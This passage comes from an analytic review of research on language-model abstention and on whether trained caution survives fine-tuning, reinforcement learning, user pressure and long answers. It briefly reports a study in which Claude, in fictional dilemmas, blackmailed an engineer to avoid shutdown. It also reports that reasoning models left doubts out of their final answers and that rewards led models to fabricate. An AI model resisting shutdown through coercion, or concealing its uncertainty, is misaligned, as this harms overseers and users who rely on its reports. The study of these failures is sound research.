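Abstain-R1 did better. Its abstention rate on unanswerable questions was 52 points higher than that of the untrained model with the ordinary prompt, but 40 of those points came from its special prompt. Training added the other 12 and also raised unnecessary abstention by three points. Because Abstain-R1 had not been trained with retrieved documents, this is modest evidence that trained caution can carry over to a new setting and still distinguish, to some degree, between unanswerable and answerable questions. This result would not pass a strict removal test, because all these models had prompts that invited them to abstain.

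A model can also score well on familiar questions but fail to generalize. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example, although it concerns conduct, not facts. Researchers at Anthropic wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, which cut misbehavior on the test from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about values, the rate fell to 3%, and adding more of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

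Yet training on such lookalike cases did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. This produced a similar improvement on the test and better results in the audits, with less than a twentieth as much text as the largest set of lookalike cases. Teaching a model to explain why a claim is doubtful might likewise carry over to more situations than teaching it to say "I don't know" to trivia questions. Testing that idea on facts would require comparing the two kinds of training on unfamiliar subjects.

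### After training on new facts

Companies often fine-tune a model on information it lacks, such as recent news or internal records. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects abstention. Both models they used, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already declined questions about unknown subjects before this training. The researchers taught each model one of three sets of facts, two invented and one drawn from news stories from the first half of 2025.

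Researchers asked Llama whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but he died after Llama's training data ended, and the model replied that it had no information. After the researchers fine-tuned all its weights on an unrelated set of invented facts, it answered that a 14-year-old boy had died. A version fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of add-on weights, named Ringo Starr.

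The researchers then asked questions the models had no way of answering, and people judged whether each reply properly admitted that the model didn't know. The ranges cover the three sets of facts.

| Method of teaching the new facts | Llama: appropriate abstentions | Qwen: appropriate abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0–13% | 5–15% |
| R-Tuning | 0–2% | 5–19% |
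| Mixing in other unfamiliar material (experience replay) | 49–81% | 64–78% |
| SEAT | 95–98% | 99–100% |

All the methods taught the new facts almost perfectly. After ordinary fine-tuning, however, the model never abstained, even on subjects unrelated to those facts. This is probably because the training consisted of questions with answers, which gave the model constant practice in answering.

Shen and colleagues also looked at plots of Llama's activations. In the original model, invented subjects formed a separate cluster from well-known facts. After the model was fine-tuned on one set of invented subjects, the clusters merged, even for invented subjects not in that set. The plots show only a few directions in the activations, though, so the model may still have distinguished known from unknown subjects in another direction.

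The paper gives a bound that links the activations to the behavior:

change in abstention ≤ L × ‖W‖ × average movement of the final activations

W turns the final activations into token scores, and ‖W‖ measures how much W can magnify a change in those activations. L limits how fast the tendency to abstain can change with the scores. The average covers questions on which the model should abstain. If the activations on these questions barely change, abstention can't change much. But the activations could also change a lot without affecting abstention.

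SEAT tries to limit this movement in two ways. It freezes a random 80% of the weights and changes only the rest. It also makes a copy of each training example in which an invented name replaces the subject, and minimizes

loss on the new facts + γ × D(p‖q)

Here p and q are the next-token probabilities of the original and new models on the copies, D is the KL divergence defined earlier, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If a training example gives a fact about one singer, the new model must respond to the same question about a made-up singer as the original model did.

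Both parts contributed. On one invented set, Llama still abstained on 63% of the unanswerable questions with the altered copies alone, 81% with frozen weights alone, and 95% with both. The models also still answered about 99% of questions about well-known facts correctly, so they were not refusing everything.

Presenting new facts as documents rather than chats might be another remedy. Kutasov and colleagues taught Claude about its constitution, Anthropic's account of how it should behave, using either documents or the same material rewritten as chats. Claude did better on tests of recall and hallucination about the constitution when it was trained on the documents. The researchers suspect that chat examples containing unfamiliar information may teach a model that the assistant makes things up. Shen and colleagues did not compare these formats, so it isn't clear whether using documents would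 preserve abstention in their setting.

### After training on problems with checkable answers

Developers also train models on maths and programming problems, where a program can check the result. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how this training affects abstention, using 20 sets of questions. Most of the questions on which a model should abstain have no good answer, because they rest on a false assumption or leave out something essential. For example, one question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but it leaves out the dog's weight.

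The researchers followed Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then training on people's preferences between answers raised abstention on most kinds of question. Reinforcement learning on maths and instructions with checkable results then lowered it. But abstention on questions with missing context dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers think the fine-tuning examples may have included too few such questions.

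They also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less often on average, and did worse even in maths and science. Their reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. This resembles the gap between the warnings in a model's activations and what it writes, except that here the model had already put the warning into words.

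A model that improves can reasonably abstain less, as happened in one of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs on school maths. But improvement doesn't justify answering problems that lack the information needed to solve them.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested reinforcement learning more directly by training four small models. The models earned a reward for right answers to about 40,000 competition maths problems and nothing for wrong answers or refusals. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Even so, the share of unanswerable word problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused fell from 30% to 8% after training, and the other models showed similar drops.

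In one test problem, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive positive integers, and the model must find that number from the average of the rest. In the original problem, the set starts at 1, so the answer is 7. Without that detail, 7, 21, 37 and 40 all fit. A model trained in the standard way assumed that the set had 18 numbers and answered 37.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for refusing to answer those. The table compares models trained without and with this change.

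| Model | Unanswerable maths refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | Accuracy on GSM8K maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The remedy worked well on three of the four models. The smallest needed about 30% unanswerable problems in its training data before it refused most of them. Larger shares also lowered accuracy on answerable maths. At 50%, Llama's average fell from 36% to 25%. Some of this drop may come from flaws in the altered problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13% of the alterations had failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem, so the reward sometimes taught the model to refuse without good reason.

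Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, but the factual test can't establish this. It includes questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. The researchers did not test factual questions that have answers, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. Hallucinations usually concern questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, and recognizing those is a different skill from noticing that a problem is impossible.

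### Whether trained caution would survive

None of these three studies of later training began with a model that the researchers themselves had trained for caution. Tülu comes closest, because its early training stages raised abstention before reinforcement learning lowered it. Shen and colleagues tested R-Tuning as a way to protect existing abstention while a model learned new facts. R-Tuning's failure to do so doesn't show how a model already trained with R-Tuning would fare in later training.

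A direct test would be to train a model such as TruthRL's Llama on maths or new facts, then ask it the original questions again. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) similarly tracks a reasoning skill through the next stage of training. Training repeatedly on the same solutions helped at first but left the skill fragile. Models that seemed to have lost their mathematical ability regained it after training only on the format of answers. Lost abstention may likewise be easier to restore than to teach from scratch.

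Some evidence suggests that trained behavior can last. Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of a small Claude model on documents about its constitution, followed by ordinary or carefully chosen chat examples, and then applied reinforcement learning. The copies kept their advantage over a copy that had not seen the documents. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed in roughly the same direction as the earlier training. Maths training that rewards only right answers would be a much harder test of caution.

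The known remedies also depend on whoever does the later training. A developer can include unanswerable problems in its own reinforcement learning, but it can't make people who download the weights use SEAT or a similar method. A company that fine-tunes a cautious model on its own records should therefore measure abstention again, using both questions the model can answer and questions it can't.

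### Under pressure to answer

When a user insists on an answer, a well-trained model should guess only if the user would welcome a guess, and it should make clear that it is guessing. Welcoming a guess lowers the penalty for being wrong, λ in Chow's rule, so an answer with a 30% chance of being right may be worth giving. If the user only repeats the question or says that the model must know, the model should still abstain, because neither the penalty nor its chance of being right has changed.

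The clearest result for a trained model comes from Chen, Asai and colleagues, whose version of Qwen3-8B went back to guessing on short questions when the prompt demanded it. This may not be a failure when users ask for the guess themselves, since they know what they are getting. But a company could put the same demand in a system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation, and its customers would not know the answers were guesses.

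RLFR provides weaker evidence on long answers. The request for specific details probably put mild pressure on the trained model, which achieved a 10% reduction. The base model received the same request, so the comparison doesn't show how much larger the reduction would have been without that request.

The way a question is framed can also put pressure on a model to answer. Each *DeclineCraft* question opens with a short scene, such as a player riding a horse across the plains, which draws attention to familiar parts of the game. When the researchers removed these scenes, correct abstentions by ten ordinary models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, while the models attempted about as many answerable questions as before. Removing the scenes also changed which passages the search retrieved, so the models' response to the wording may not account for the whole difference.

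Prompts can increase abstention as strongly as they can reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, so the reasoning models had not completely lost the ability to abstain. A single sentence permitting "I don't know" had little effect on the models that Shi and colleagues had trained on maths, perhaps because it was less detailed than the system prompt or because the maths training had weakened abstention more.

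In a smaller *DeclineCraft* test, six ordinary models received one passage per question. When told to answer only from that passage, they declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. With the benchmark's usual prompt, they declined 5–19% of the answerable questions. Many of the extra refusals were correct under the stricter instruction, because the passage often lacked the answer. Still, such large shifts suggest that an instruction never to say "I don't know" could also have a strong effect.

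The RLFR, TruthRL and KARL results all come from single exchanges, so they don't show what happens when a user asks again. A useful test would compare each trained model with its base model under four conditions: a neutral prompt, a user who insists twice, a user who asks for a labeled guess, and a system prompt that forbids abstention. If the trained model makes fewer false claims only under the neutral prompt, its caution doesn't last under pressure. The grader would also need to distinguish labeled guesses from guesses stated as facts.

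### Over long answers and conversations

Reasoning before answering can reduce caution even when the weights stay the same. *DeclineCraft* includes 13 ordinary models that can answer either directly or after reasoning. Without retrieved passages, reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstentions by 14 percentage points on average. Just over half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and the rest became attempted answers. With retrieved passages, reasoning made almost no difference on average, although it helped some models and hurt others.

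Kirichenko and colleagues varied the reasoning limit of s1.1, one of their two reasoning models, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, the model solved more answerable maths problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones did not improve on one set and got worse on another. s1.1 had not been trained for caution. A model rewarded for detecting missing information might use the extra tokens better, and Shi and colleagues modified their training to encourage this.

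More material in the context can have a similar effect. *DeclineCraft* tested 40 configurations (27 models, 13 of them both with and without reasoning). With one search per question, they correctly abstained on an average of 56.4% of unanswerable questions. When the models could request up to two more searches, the average fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than one percentage point.

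In one case, a model had to describe the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off date. After one search, it correctly said that it lacked the information. After further searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube, treated the two as the same creature, and described the wrong one. Related passages can apparently make a model more likely to answer even when it still lacks the information it needs.

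The number of passages explains part of the drop. Across 11 models, the correct abstention rate averaged 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten passages from a single search, and 44.9% with repeated searches. Repeated searching also changes the search terms and requires the model to judge whether it has enough information, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of length.

These tests all measure a single decision to answer or abstain. In a long answer, caution could weaken from one paragraph to the next, and an average over the whole answer would not show this. Suppose the base model makes 10 unsupported claims in the first half of its answers and 10 in the second. A trained model that makes 9 in each half has a policy reduction of 10%. So does one that makes 8 in the first half and 10 in the second, although it improves on the base model only in the first half.

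The remedy is to calculate the reduction separately for each part of the answer:

reduction in part k = 1 − u(trained, k) / u(base, k)

where u is the average number of unsupported claims in that part. The total number of claims in each part would have to appear alongside it, because a model that stops early makes no errors in the parts it never writes.

The benefit of training could grow or shrink as an answer gets longer. One false claim often leads to others, so preventing early errors should help more as the answer continues. But the trained model still makes many errors, and continuing from text that contains them could make it less cautious. The effect could also go either way across a conversation. An honest "I don't know" in the first reply may make later replies more careful, much as inserted retractions did in RLFR, while a confident fabrication may lead to later replies that support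 it.

The RLFR figures are averages over whole answers, so they don't show whether the caution lasts from the start of an answer to its end. Anyone could test this by sorting the flagged claims in Goodfire's online viewer by position. Testing whether the caution lasts through a conversation would require new data. The base and trained models would answer the same series of questions, and a grader would count the unsupported claims at each turn.
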